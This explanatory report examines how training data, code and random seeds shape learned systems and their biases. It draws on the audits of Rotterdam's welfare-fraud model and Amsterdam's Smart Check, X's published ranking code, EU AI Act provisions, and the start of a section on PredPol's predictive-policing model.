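# How far training data determine the behaviour and biases of learned systems

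## What shapes the behaviour of a system that learns from data

In machine learning, programmers supply examples instead of writing the rules that the software follows. Police forces, welfare offices, courts, hospitals and banks use such software for decisions such as where to patrol, whom to investigate and whom to lend to, and chatbots are built with related methods. Researchers and journalists have repeatedly found that these systems treat groups of people differently in ways that nobody explicitly programmed. The differences could come from the code, the records used as examples, the choice of outcome to predict, or accidents of training. Anyone who wants to foresee or correct the differences needs to know their source.

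In hand-written loan software, a programmer types a rule such as "refuse anyone who has missed two payments in the past year." Anyone who can read code can find that line and see how the software will treat an applicant. To build a *learned system*, the programmer instead collects, say, 1,000 past loans, notes which borrowers repaid, and runs a program that searches for a rule matching those outcomes. The resulting rule may be a long list of numbers that no person chose.

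People arguing about bias can easily confuse the parts of such a system, so this report defines them separately. The *training code* is the written program that fits the model to the data. The *training data* are the examples, here the 1,000 loans. The *target*, or label, is the recorded outcome that the system is meant to predict, here repayment. The *random seed* is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting values and the order of the examples. The *trained model* is the set of fitted numbers, or weights, that turns a new application into a yes or a no. *Bias*, unless stated otherwise, means a systematic difference in how a system treats groups of people or in the errors it makes about them.

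Much of machine learning follows one recipe, which is to choose the rule with the smallest average error on the examples:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f \in F} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

| Symbol | Meaning | In the loan example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_i$ | what the records hold about case $i$ | income, past payments | training data |
| $y_i$ | the recorded outcome of case $i$ | repaid or not | training data, once someone has chosen the target |
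| $n$ | the number of examples | 1,000 | training data |
| $F$ | all the rules the program could possibly return | every setting of a network's weights | training code |
| $\ell$ | the loss, a penalty for a wrong answer | 1 if wrong, 0 if right | training code |
| $\hat f$ | the rule with the lowest average loss | the finished loan rule | the trained model |

A rule that gets 80 of the 1,000 loans wrong has an average loss of 0.08. If another rule in $F$ gets only 60 wrong, the recipe picks that one.

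The formula has no symbol for the seed because it specifies a goal but not how to search for a rule that meets it. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that a working program also needs a way to choose among rules that fit equally well. Neural networks usually search by stochastic gradient descent, which starts from random weights, then repeatedly looks at a few examples and changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the examples, so it affects which of the equally well-fitting rules the search ends on.

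A toy program shows how code and data together determine a system's behaviour. It counts the recorded incidents in two areas, A and B, and sends a patrol to the area with the higher count. If the records show 30 incidents in A and 10 in B, the patrol goes to A, and if the counts are swapped, it goes to B. The code is the same in both cases, so a person who had read all of it could not tell where the patrol would go without seeing the records.

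The code matters too. Suppose 1 of A's 30 incidents and 4 of B's 10 are from the last week. If the programmer changes one line so that the program counts only that week, it will send the patrol to B instead of A, even though the records are the same. Chance can also matter. If each neighbourhood had 20 incidents, the program would need another line to break the tie, and if that line were a coin toss, the outcome would depend on the random seed.

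The toy's code is so short that a reader can work out the answer for every possible pair of counts, which nobody can do for a real learned system such as a network with a million weights.

### What reading the code can establish

People who distrust an automated decision often demand that the agency publish its source code. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law review article by computer scientists and lawyers, argues that publication would settle much less than its supporters hope. Most of the argument concerns software of any kind.

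Reading code is hard even for experts. Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk, came from a common programming error. It remained for two years in code that anyone could inspect, and the best commercial tools for finding that class of error missed it. Reading the code also doesn't reveal the conditions under which it will run. Programs that draw random samples have long used the time of day as a seed, so their output depends on when someone started them. The same line of code can also behave differently depending on the version of the external software it relies on.

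Testing a program by running it and looking at its output fills some of these gaps, but it has limits. A tester can try only a finite number of inputs, and an untried input might get a different answer from an almost identical one already tried. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs also learns little about why two cases came out differently. The mathematician H. G. Rice proved a theoretical limit as well: for any non-trivial property of a program's behaviour, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

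As Kroll and colleagues recognise, Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works on all programs. A reviewer may still be able to prove a great deal about a particular program, especially if its designers built it for inspection. Reading the code and testing the program also complement each other. For example, if reading the code shows that the program handles a whole class of inputs identically, one test covers the class.

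Machine learning adds a further difficulty, because they write that the source code exposes only "the machine learning method used and not the data-driven decision rule". In the formula, the reader gets $F$ and $\ell$ but not $\hat f$. Some systems also keep learning after release, adding each new case to their training data, so any rule an agency discloses may be out of date before anyone has analysed it.

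This claim concerns only the training code. If an agency hands over the trained model, the reviewer has the rule itself and can run it on any case, even if the numbers in it are hard to interpret. Even without the model, the training code shows which facts about a person go in, what form the rule can take and which errors carry a penalty. Kroll and colleagues describe techniques programmers can use to make the learned rule satisfy a chosen definition of fairness, and a reviewer can check the code to see whether they used them. But the code does not ordinarily show which applicants the finished system turns down.

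### What only a training run can establish

Suppose an agency publishes the code, data, random seed and computing environment (the chips and supporting software) used to train a model. Together these seem to determine the trained model completely, although nobody can find out what that model is except by running the training. The code alone does not seem to be enough, because the data and the seed also affect the result. People who accept only one of these claims tend to go wrong, either by looking for the behaviour in the code or by concluding that learned systems are unpredictable by nature.

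Engineers who try to repeat training runs exactly have shown that the ingredients of a run together determine its result. *Reproducibility* (2026), a page in the documentation for the popular network-training library PyTorch, states that a program with a fixed seed and no other source of chance will draw the same random numbers every time in the same environment. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes work by Chen and colleagues, who exactly reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model.

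The guarantee does not hold across different environments, because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a sum affects its result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Graphics chips split long sums over thousands of parallel lanes, and different chips split them differently. The same seed also produces different sequences of random numbers on a CPU, an NVIDIA chip and an Apple chip.

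In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), Summers and Dinneen trained pairs of networks under identical conditions, except that they changed one starting weight in one network by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. The trained models differed about as much as models do when other sources of chance vary. Rounding differences are therefore enough to make training produce a different model, which sometimes scores just as well on the usual tests but behaves differently elsewhere (*underspecification*).

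The dependence on hardware can be removed. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a language model with 1.61 billion weights whose training anyone can replay, bit for bit, on ordinary computers. They fixed the order of every sum, made each random number depend only on the seed and its position in the sequence, and published the data, the code and a digital fingerprint of every training step. Training cost roughly five times as much as with standard software. No single machine could feasibly replay the entire run, so they plan to have many volunteers check a few steps each.

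Donaghy and colleagues write that an auditor can then be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". This overstates what a replay shows. A successful replay proves that the declared data and code produced this model and that nobody added anything else. That is useful, but it does not show how the model treats people. The auditors of Open-1B also check a step by carrying it out again, which confirms the point about running the training. An auditor can work out the patrol counter's result by hand, and some simple statistical methods have a formula that gives the fitted numbers directly. Nobody has such a shortcut for large neural networks.

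### Why examples do not settle the rule

Code without data leaves a system's behaviour open, but the data do not fully determine it either. Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule, so the code also helps determine which rule the system learns.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the theorems with an example about bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Someone has tasted six kinds and disliked them all. The remaining two could both be bad, both be good, or be one of each in either order, and all four possibilities are consistent with what the taster knows. Whatever a learner predicts for the two untasted kinds, it is right about both in one possibility, about one in two possibilities, and about neither in the fourth, so averaged over the four, every learner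 does exactly as well as a coin toss.

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a general result of this type, now known as a no-free-lunch theorem. If errors are counted in the usual way, then for any two learning methods there are, loosely speaking, as many possible targets on which the first predicts unseen cases better as there are on which the second does. By this count, cross-validation, the standard practice of setting some examples aside and choosing the method that predicts them best, does only as well as choosing the method that predicts them worst.

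Few people take that as a reason to stop using cross-validation, nor does it follow from the theorem that they should. The average gives equal weight to every conceivable world, including all those in which the past has no bearing on the future. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They draw a smaller lesson, that any procedure that reaches conclusions from data alone must have an *inductive bias*, a built-in preference among the rules that fit. The idea is older than the theorem. In a survey of the subject, Gordon and desJardins quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from agreement with the examples themselves. Bias in this sense does not imply unfairness, and a system without it could not learn anything.

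Researchers dispute how much differences in inductive bias matter in practice. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert argues that a method's performance depends on how well its bias matches the targets that actually occur. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that for neural networks and real data the match is generally good. Real data contain a lot of regularity, so a short program can reproduce them, whereas nearly all the data sets in Wolpert's average are patternless. Networks also seem to be biased toward regularity. When the team rearranged tables of airline delays and advertising clicks as images and fed them to networks designed for photographs, even these networks favoured the correct labels over random ones. Untrained language models with random weights favoured simple number sequences.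 If most popular methods share a bias toward simple patterns, swapping one for another should change less than the theorem suggests, and more of the difference between two systems should come from their data.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn doubt that simplicity can explain this much. A rule that is short in one notation may be long in another, and they know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual rule with success on new cases. The older theory had a theorem about the whole set of rules $F$. If $F$ is limited enough, good results on the training examples probably mean good results on new cases.

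Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that the older account fits neural networks badly. They trained a network called Inception on a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, including cats, ships and trucks, once with the correct labels and once, using the same settings, with labels drawn at random. It reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training pictures both times. On new pictures, the version trained on true labels scored about 86 per cent and the version trained on random labels about 10 per cent, the same as guessing. The set of rules the network could learn was therefore broad enough to include one that fitted random labels, yet training on the true labels still found one that worked on new pictures. On the much larger ImageNet collection, a network fitted more than 95 per cent of about a million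 random labels spread over 1,000 categories.

The experiment is usually taken as good evidence that behaviour comes from the data rather than the code. The same architecture and settings produced a useful classifier or a useless one, depending only on the labels. But the results also contain evidence for the role of code, which gets less attention. A plainer type of network, with slightly more weights than Inception, also fitted the true labels perfectly, yet it scored only 52 per cent on new pictures, more than 30 points below Inception. Both networks had learned from the same examples, so the difference came from the architecture, which is part of the code.

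According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, it remains unexplained why the fitted rules work as well as they do. Part of the explanation may be how gradient descent chooses among solutions that fit the data equally well. In linear regression with at least as many input variables as examples, where many solutions fit perfectly, it provably ends on the one with the smallest weights overall. This preference is a by-product of the search method and isn't specified in any line of the program, so someone reading the code could easily miss it. For large networks, nobody has fully worked out what the corresponding preference is.

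### How records carry the bias of their source

The networks in the random-label experiment fitted false labels as readily as true ones. Minimising average loss does not distinguish accurate records from inaccurate ones, or fair decisions from unfair ones. Training can pick up any regularity in the records, including those that come from the people and institutions that kept them. Kroll and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Barocas and Selbst, give several examples, and it helps to sort them by what went wrong with the records.

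Who gets recorded can bias training data. Of the people New York police stopped on the street between 2004 and 2012, 83 per cent were Black or Hispanic, though those groups made up 52 per cent of the city's residents. Kroll and colleagues warn that a program trained on such stops may come to associate the traits of these groups with successful policing, simply because they make up most of the records. Whether it does depends on what the programmer has it compute. Suppose police stop 800 people from one group and 100 from another, and find a weapon on 5 per cent of each. A program that counts weapons gets 40 for the first group and 5 for the second, and directs police towards the first. One that calculates weapons per stop gets the same figure for both.

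Another problem is that the recorded outcome may not be the one that matters. One hospital built a program to sort medical school applicants by imitating earlier admissions decisions, which had disfavoured women and racial minorities. The program predicted who would have been admitted, not who would make a good doctor, and more accurate records would not have changed that. Clicks are another convenient outcome. Google's advertising system showed ads for arrest records more often beside searches for names common among Black Americans, probably because users had clicked on them more often there. If so, the software predicted clicks correctly, and the prejudice came from the users.

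Records can also give the wrong outcome, and the effect depends largely on whether the errors are spread evenly. When Zhang and colleagues replaced a growing share of their training labels with random ones, the networks still fitted every training set perfectly, but their accuracy on new pictures declined steadily. Random errors like these make a system less accurate without biasing it in any particular direction. But if a supervisor marks down one group's work and not another's, the errors form a pattern that the system can learn like any other.

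Training data can also leave people out. A firm that has hired few women has little evidence about how women perform, so its predictions about them will probably be less reliable. Worse, the firm learns how applicants perform only if it hires them. Statisticians speak of *selective labels* when outcomes exist only for the people on whom someone chose to act. If a model wrongly rates women as weak candidates, the firm will hire mostly men and get no evidence of the mistake from the women it rejected. Kroll and colleagues suggest hiring some low-rated candidates at random and tracking how they do. This works for hiring but is harder to imagine for bail or surgery.

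Deleting the column that states sex or race does not reliably solve these problems, because other columns can act as proxies for it. Average time in a job can indicate gender where women leave work to have children, and a postcode can indicate race while also carrying information that a lender may legitimately want. The people who build the system again decide which columns to keep. They can also skew this choice deliberately and make the bias appear to come from the data, a practice that Kroll and colleagues call masking.

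### Three claims to test

Public arguments about learned systems draw on three general claims, often without separating them. The nine cases below are relevant to all three because they vary or reveal different factors that shape a system's behaviour.

1. *Code alone does not predict behaviour.* The toy patrol program illustrates this, but real training code might still allow useful predictions, for example about which kinds of people a system will handle badly. It takes a case in which outsiders obtained the code to find out how much they could foresee from it.
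2. *Biased data make biased systems.* As a warning this is plainly sensible. As a law it would have to hold whatever the target and whatever the programmer did about the problem, and it would fail if skewed records sometimes yielded an even-handed system, or sound records a skewed one.
3. *Data alone determine behaviour.* Some people who train large models come close to saying so. The claim is in trouble wherever two systems learn from identical examples and then treat the same person differently.

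## Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model: what the code revealed and what it did not

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a learned system to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consultancy Accenture helped build it. The system gave every recipient a risk score between 0 and 1, and investigators were likely to contact people in the top tenth of the ranking. Some investigations required only bank statements or proof of address, while others involved home visits in which officials reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors could cost people their benefits.

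Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, and the magazine WIRED published a detailed examination of this system in March 2023. Lighthouse had sent more than 100 information requests across a dozen countries, and of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam agreed to share its code. The reporters got the other materials later, one at a time, so it is possible to see what each added.

### What the reporters obtained, and in what order

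The city responded to the first request by providing the training code, a list of variables and their relative importance, its own evaluations of the model and the handbook its data scientists used. Without the training data, the reporters could carry out only a partial audit, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, an early story produced with the broadcaster VPRO.

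*Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how the reporters got the rest. Over the following year the city sent descriptions of the variables and eventually the trained model. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), it gave up the model only when it faced possible court action. The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent a web file with charts of each variable's distribution. In the file's source code, the reporters found the real rows of data behind the charts. The rows contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes. They also lacked the outcome, so the reporters never learned which of these people had broken the rules. Rotterdam later confirmed that it had disclosed the rows by mistake.

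| Item, in order of arrival | What the reporters could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Training code | how the city built the model, and that it had written a test for unequal treatment of groups |
| Variable list | 315 inputs, about 20 of them on language; age matters most |
| The city's evaluations | the model found fraud only 50 per cent better than random selection |
| Trained model | the score of any real or invented person |
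| Training data, without outcomes | who was in the sample, and realistic profiles to score |

Race, ethnicity and place of birth were not among the model's inputs, but Dutch language skills were, and these can act as a proxy for ethnicity. The variable descriptions also showed that the system coded caseworkers' comments crudely. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a republication of the WIRED article, it converted a comment to 1 and an empty comment field to 0, so a note that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" counted the same as a note praising that person's ambition. The manual for caseworkers did not mention that their notes affected the score.

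Age was nearly three times as important as the next variable, but this kind of importance ranking measures only how much a variable moves the scores, not in which direction. The ranking would look the same if the model gave higher scores to older people instead of younger ones. The code also included a script that tested whether people of a given gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the high scores. Rotterdam confirmed that it had never used the script, although someone reading the code might reasonably have assumed that it had. The city's director of income, Annemarie de Rotte, said that the city had run similar tests, however, and found that some groups were over-represented.

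### How the model produced a score

The model was a *gradient boosting machine*, which adds together many small decision trees. A decision tree sorts people by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person is female. Each answer leads to another question, until the person reaches an end point, or leaf, that carries a number. Rotterdam's model had 500 trees with up to nine questions each. It added up the numbers and scaled the total to lie between 0 and 1:

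$$\text{score}(x) = s\big(h_1(x) + h_2(x) + \dots + h_{500}(x)\big)$$

Here $h_1(x)$ is the number that the first tree gives to person $x$, and $s$ does the scaling. Training builds the trees in sequence, each one to correct the errors of those before it. Suppose the first tree gives everyone under 40 the same number, but in the records, those with debts broke the rules more often than that number implies. A later tree can then include a question about debts and add a little to those people's totals. The programmers decided how many trees to use and how large to make them, while training on the records supplied the questions, the cut-off ages and the numbers at the leaves.

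This structure makes it hard to work out the effect of any one trait, even with access to the trained model. If a tree splits on gender early on, men and women go down different branches with different tests. Being male may then raise one person's score and lower another's. The reporters had to run experiments to find the effects.

### Changing one trait at a time

To test the effect of gender, Braun and colleagues made two copies of the training data, one with everyone set to male and the other with everyone set to female. They left all other entries unchanged and ran both copies through the model, so any difference in scores could come only from the gender entry. They then counted how many people in each copy scored above the cut-off for the top tenth. By this measure, the model flagged women 1.25 times as often as men.

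They also compared the real men and women in the data. The women scored on average only 0.01 higher than the men, but changing gender alone made a difference of almost 0.02. Other traits that were more common among the men must have raised their scores and hidden part of the effect. By contrast, most of the parents' disadvantage came from traits that tend to accompany parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. Real parents were over-represented among the high scores by a factor of almost 1.7, but the factor was only 1.09 when the reporters gave everyone one child and changed nothing else.

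Language and age had larger effects. The model flagged people 2.22 times as often when the reporters set all the variables on Dutch proficiency to poor as when they set them all to good. Changing age alone could raise the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. Real recipients with money problems were more than twice as likely to exceed the cut-off as those without.

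Small effects added up to a large change in rank, as WIRED's article shows with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam. He stands at place 16,815 in a ranking of 30,000, where people with the highest numbers face investigation. Changing him to a woman moves the profile up 4,542 places. Two children add another 2,134, a recent break-up after a long relationship 3,267, and trouble paying bills 1,959. The profile ends at about place 28,700, well inside the top tenth, which begins at 27,000. The places are estimates because the reporters did not have the city's real ranking. They generated 30,000 scores from the average and spread the city had given them, and ranked their profiles among them.

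Changing one trait at a time can also produce profiles that few real people match, such as a person over 60 with a young child. As a check, the team repeated its tests on artificial data designed to resemble the real records and got mostly similar results.

The experiment shows that the model treated groups differently, but not that the difference was unfounded, since a program meant to find people at higher risk will give some groups higher scores if they do break the rules more often. Testing that would have required the missing outcomes, and ideally outcomes for people the city had chosen at random. But the model's poor accuracy weakens this defence. Random checks in Rotterdam found a violation in about 21 per cent of cases, so a model that did 50 per cent better would find one in roughly 32 per cent of its investigations and nothing in the rest. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed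 the city's accuracy curve, was harsher and called the model "essentially random guessing".

### Where the training data came from

Rotterdam trained the model on data on 12,707 people it had investigated, each labelled by whether investigators had found a violation. This is a case of selective labels, because the city had no outcome for anyone it had not investigated. About half of the people in the training data had a violation on record, compared with 21 per cent of people checked at random.

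The city had chosen some of these people at random and others because of anonymous tips. It also chose people through theme checks, in which investigators looked at a whole category, such as all men in a particular postcode. The city retrained the model every year, so later training data also included people the model had selected.

Mixing these methods can create a false pattern even if nobody intended to discriminate. Suppose 20 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women break the rules. The city picks 1,000 men at random and finds 200 violations. It investigates 1,000 women after tips from neighbours, and because half the tips are right, it finds 500. A model trained on these records will learn that women are two and a half times as likely to break the rules, though the difference comes entirely from how the city chose whom to check. Braun and colleagues give a similar example, but they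 could not tell whether anything like it had happened, because the city would not say how it had selected each person.

Young people were almost absent from the training data. People under 27 made up nearly 7 per cent of the city's welfare recipients, so a representative sample would have included about 880 of them, but the data contained only 52. Youth nevertheless raised scores more than any other trait. With so few examples, the model's score for a 22-year-old rested either on a handful of cases or on a pattern among older people that its trees also applied to younger ones. A tree that splits people by whether they are under 35, for instance, treats a 22-year-old exactly like a 34-year-old unless a later split separates them.

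The target also did not distinguish deliberate fraud from a failure to report a small change in income or living situation, and the city says that many recipients do not understand the reporting process. Someone who misread a Dutch form and someone who hid a second job both counted as a "yes", so poor Dutch could predict the target without predicting dishonesty.

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said that its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the selection of variables four times before it stopped using the model in 2021. The city acknowledged that no such model could be completely free of bias. It agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background, but pointed out that some people born in the Netherlands also have low literacy. De Rotte said that the city had given the reporters "maximum insight" partly to learn from others.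 The city had been less candid in 2021, when the councillor Richard Moti insisted that there was no bias in the algorithm's input or output.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Officials in Amsterdam knew about these failures and set out to avoid them. Their system, Smart Check, was meant to pick out new welfare applications that deserved a closer look, a job caseworkers did by hand. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), republished from MIT Technology Review, describes how the city consulted outside experts, tested for bias and asked a council of welfare recipients for advice. The council opposed the project, but its comments led the city to drop age and several other variables.

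Smart Check used 15 inputs, compared with 315 in Rotterdam's model, and excluded gender, nationality and age. The designers also avoided obvious proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose score is essentially a sum of separate contributions from the inputs, so that a caseworker can see which inputs raised it. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

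The city chose to measure fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports, whose reporters analysed Smart Check for eight months, gives figures for the first version of the model which show that the direction of the bias depends on this choice. The model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent of all Dutch applicants, so by the city's measure it was biased against the non-Dutch. But of the applicants it flagged, 33 per cent of the non-Dutch and 40 per cent of the Dutch were flagged wrongly, so by that measure it was biased against the Dutch.

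The first trial, on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, had no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then measured its caseworkers in the same way, which few agencies do. The caseworkers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

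The model learned from records that this manual process produced, but its errors ran in the opposite direction. If it had simply copied the prejudices of the people behind its data, it would have erred in the same direction as they did. One possible explanation is that caseworkers sent Dutch applicants for investigation on weaker grounds. More of those investigations would then have found nothing, and a model trained on the results would learn to give Dutch applicants lower scores. Lighthouse's analysis does not show whether this happened.

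To correct its model, Amsterdam reweighted the training data. Training normally counts each example equally when averaging the losses, but a programmer can make some count for more. Suppose the records contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom deserved investigation, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. The programmer gives a weight of 1.25 to the 40 Western applicants who deserved investigation and the 40 non-Western applicants who did not. Everyone else gets a weight of 0.83. In the weighted data, half of each group deserves investigation, so nationality no longer helps to predict the outcome. These figures are invented, but Amsterdam shifted its weights in the same directions.

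On the trial applications, the corrected model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. But the correction widened some other gaps, including the one between parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged more often, and other people. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, had warned of a similar problem in a letter, arguing that a correction for migrants as a whole might leave migrant women or migrants in a particular district no better off.

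In 2023 the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. (Lighthouse dates the pilot to June to August; the city's own Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July.) The model sent more people for investigation rather than fewer, and it was no better than a caseworker at picking the right people. Bias also returned, in the opposite direction. The model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others.

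The model flagged far too many people for investigation because more than half of its training examples were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. A higher cut-off score would have fixed this. Nobody has a comparable explanation for the reversed bias. The pilot covered different applicants from the trial, and because there were fewer than 1,600 of them, chance may account for some of the change.

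The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about another year of testing but conceded the city could not say for certain that the model was not discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, who was in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a system with such a bias. Applications went back to the caseworkers. The city had measured their bias against women and Dutch nationals but had not corrected it.

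The public register still contains the claim, written before the pilot, that the model treats groups more equally than current practice does on almost all sensitive characteristics. This was a fair account of the trial, and an inspector who had seen the code, trained model, data and trial results would probably have approved Smart Check. Only the live applications showed that the claim did not hold.

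### What an inspector needs to see

Twitter offered a different kind of openness in March 2023, when it published much of the code that chooses posts for users' "For You" feeds but withheld the training data and model weights, partly to protect users' privacy. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out that the release therefore lacked the ranking rule. A former executive told Fortune (2023) that opening the algorithm would require opening the training set, and called the release mostly "smoke and mirrors". The Rotterdam case suggests that this slightly overstates the need for the training set, because the reporters got most of their findings from the trained model, though they needed realistic profiles of people to run through it.

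X, formerly Twitter, released new code in January 2026, and PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that its owner, Elon Musk, promised monthly updates. In the notes to its May release, X (2026) wrote that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" and now relied on a neural network instead. The media researcher Gregor Wiedemann argued in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that this made the published code less informative. In earlier versions, a reader could find lines that singled out Musk's posts or distinguished Republicans from Democrats. Wiedemann thinks any such preference is now in the trained model, which has probably learned to favour posts that make people angry because these draw reactions. This is plausible, but the code alone cannot confirm or refute it.

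X went further in its August 2026 release, publishing the code it uses to train the network and, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), the real multipliers in its ranking formula. The network estimates how likely a viewer is to take each of a range of actions, and the program multiplies each probability by a fixed number and adds up the results. The multiplier is 0.5 for a like, 20 for copying the link to share it, and −234 for reporting the post.

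These weights reveal a good deal about what X wants from its users, but they do not determine what anybody sees. Suppose the network gives post A a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 0.1 per cent chance that the viewer copies the link. Its score is 0.5 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.001, or 0.07. Post B has a 4 per cent chance of a like and a 0.5 per cent chance of a copied link, so it scores 0.12 and ranks above A. If the network also gives B a 0.03 per cent chance of being reported by the viewer, B's score falls by 0.07 to 0.05, below A's. These probabilities come from the trained network and the viewer's history. X supplied synthetic data and smaller configurations for people who wanted to experiment. It had already released a miniature trained model in May.

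The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess, reduce or reclaim welfare benefits. This category would probably cover a model like Rotterdam's. Article 10 requires the training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Developers must also document where the data came from and look for biases that could lead to discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. A sample with 52 young people instead of 880 would be difficult to defend under this rule. Smart Check might well have passed, since its developers looked for bias and reduced what they found.

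Article 74, on inspection, reverses Twitter's order by putting data before source code. Regulators get full access to the documentation and to the data sets that developers used for training and testing, remotely if necessary. They can demand the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies, and only after tests based on the data and documentation have proved insufficient. This order seems right, given what the reporters in Rotterdam learned from each item. The weakness is that only regulators get this access, and they must keep what they see confidential, so journalists still depend on information requests and sometimes on an official's mistake.

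The Amsterdam investigation showed that outsiders can usefully test a model without holding personal data. Lighthouse designed the tests, the city ran them on its own computers, and the reporters received only totals for each group, such as how many women the model had wrongly flagged. The reporters had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. Still, they learned more about errors than their colleagues had in Rotterdam, where the outcomes stayed secret.

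For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, Article 53 requires developers to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Under the European Commission's template, developers list the main data collections and, for text gathered from the web, the largest sources, which for big companies means the top 10 per cent of internet domains by amount of content. Such a summary could show that a model learned mostly from English-language sites, but it wouldn't let anyone search for a particular document or check how the developer had filtered the text.

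Article 53 has covered new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Developers of models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The high-risk rules, including Article 10, were due to apply in August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amendment agreed in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

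Software developers have had a similar argument. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI. It requires developers to release the weights and the code for training and running the system, but not necessarily the training data. They must instead describe the data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, and say where others can get any data that are available. The Initiative argued that a stricter rule would exclude systems trained on material that nobody may lawfully republish, such as medical records.

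Critics replied that this defeats the purpose of open source. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects, objected that the public cannot reproduce a system's development if its developers may withhold the training data. The Open-1B language model meets the critics' standard because its published data let anyone repeat its training. The developers of a welfare model could hardly publish its training data without exposing the people in the records.

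People looking for bias can learn different things from a description of the data and from the data themselves. The charts that Rotterdam meant to send should have been enough to show that young people were missing. The rows it sent by accident gave the reporters real combinations of traits to run through the model. But the rows did not show how the city had chosen each person for investigation, which was what the reporters most needed to distinguish real differences between groups from those created by the city's own checks. A full description of the kind the Open Source Initiative asks for would have included this information.

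## PredPol and the police records it learned from

PredPol was an American company whose software selected which city blocks police should patrol each day. Its founders published the model, which fits on one line and contains nothing about race, so the dispute over the software has mostly been about the police records it uses. The Markup (2021), a nonprofit newsroom, reports that the company maintained that leaving out race "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" seen with other predictive systems.

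### Crimes as aftershocks

A burglary temporarily raises the risk of another one nearby, much as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks, and PredPol's founders adapted an equation that seismologists use. In *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) describe the version that police tried in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. Two of them founded the company, and three more sat on its board.

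The software divides a city into squares 150 metres wide and estimates the current crime rate in each:

$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_i^n < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_i^n)}$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_n(t)$ | expected crimes per day in square $n$ at time $t$ | the result |
| $\mu_n$ | the square's background rate | 0.02 a day, or about 7 a year |
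| $t_i^n$ | the time of each past crime recorded in the square | one burglary, today |
| $\theta$ | how many further crimes one crime directly sets off, on average | 0.3 |
| $\omega$ | how fast the extra risk fades | 0.1 a day, an average delay of ten days |

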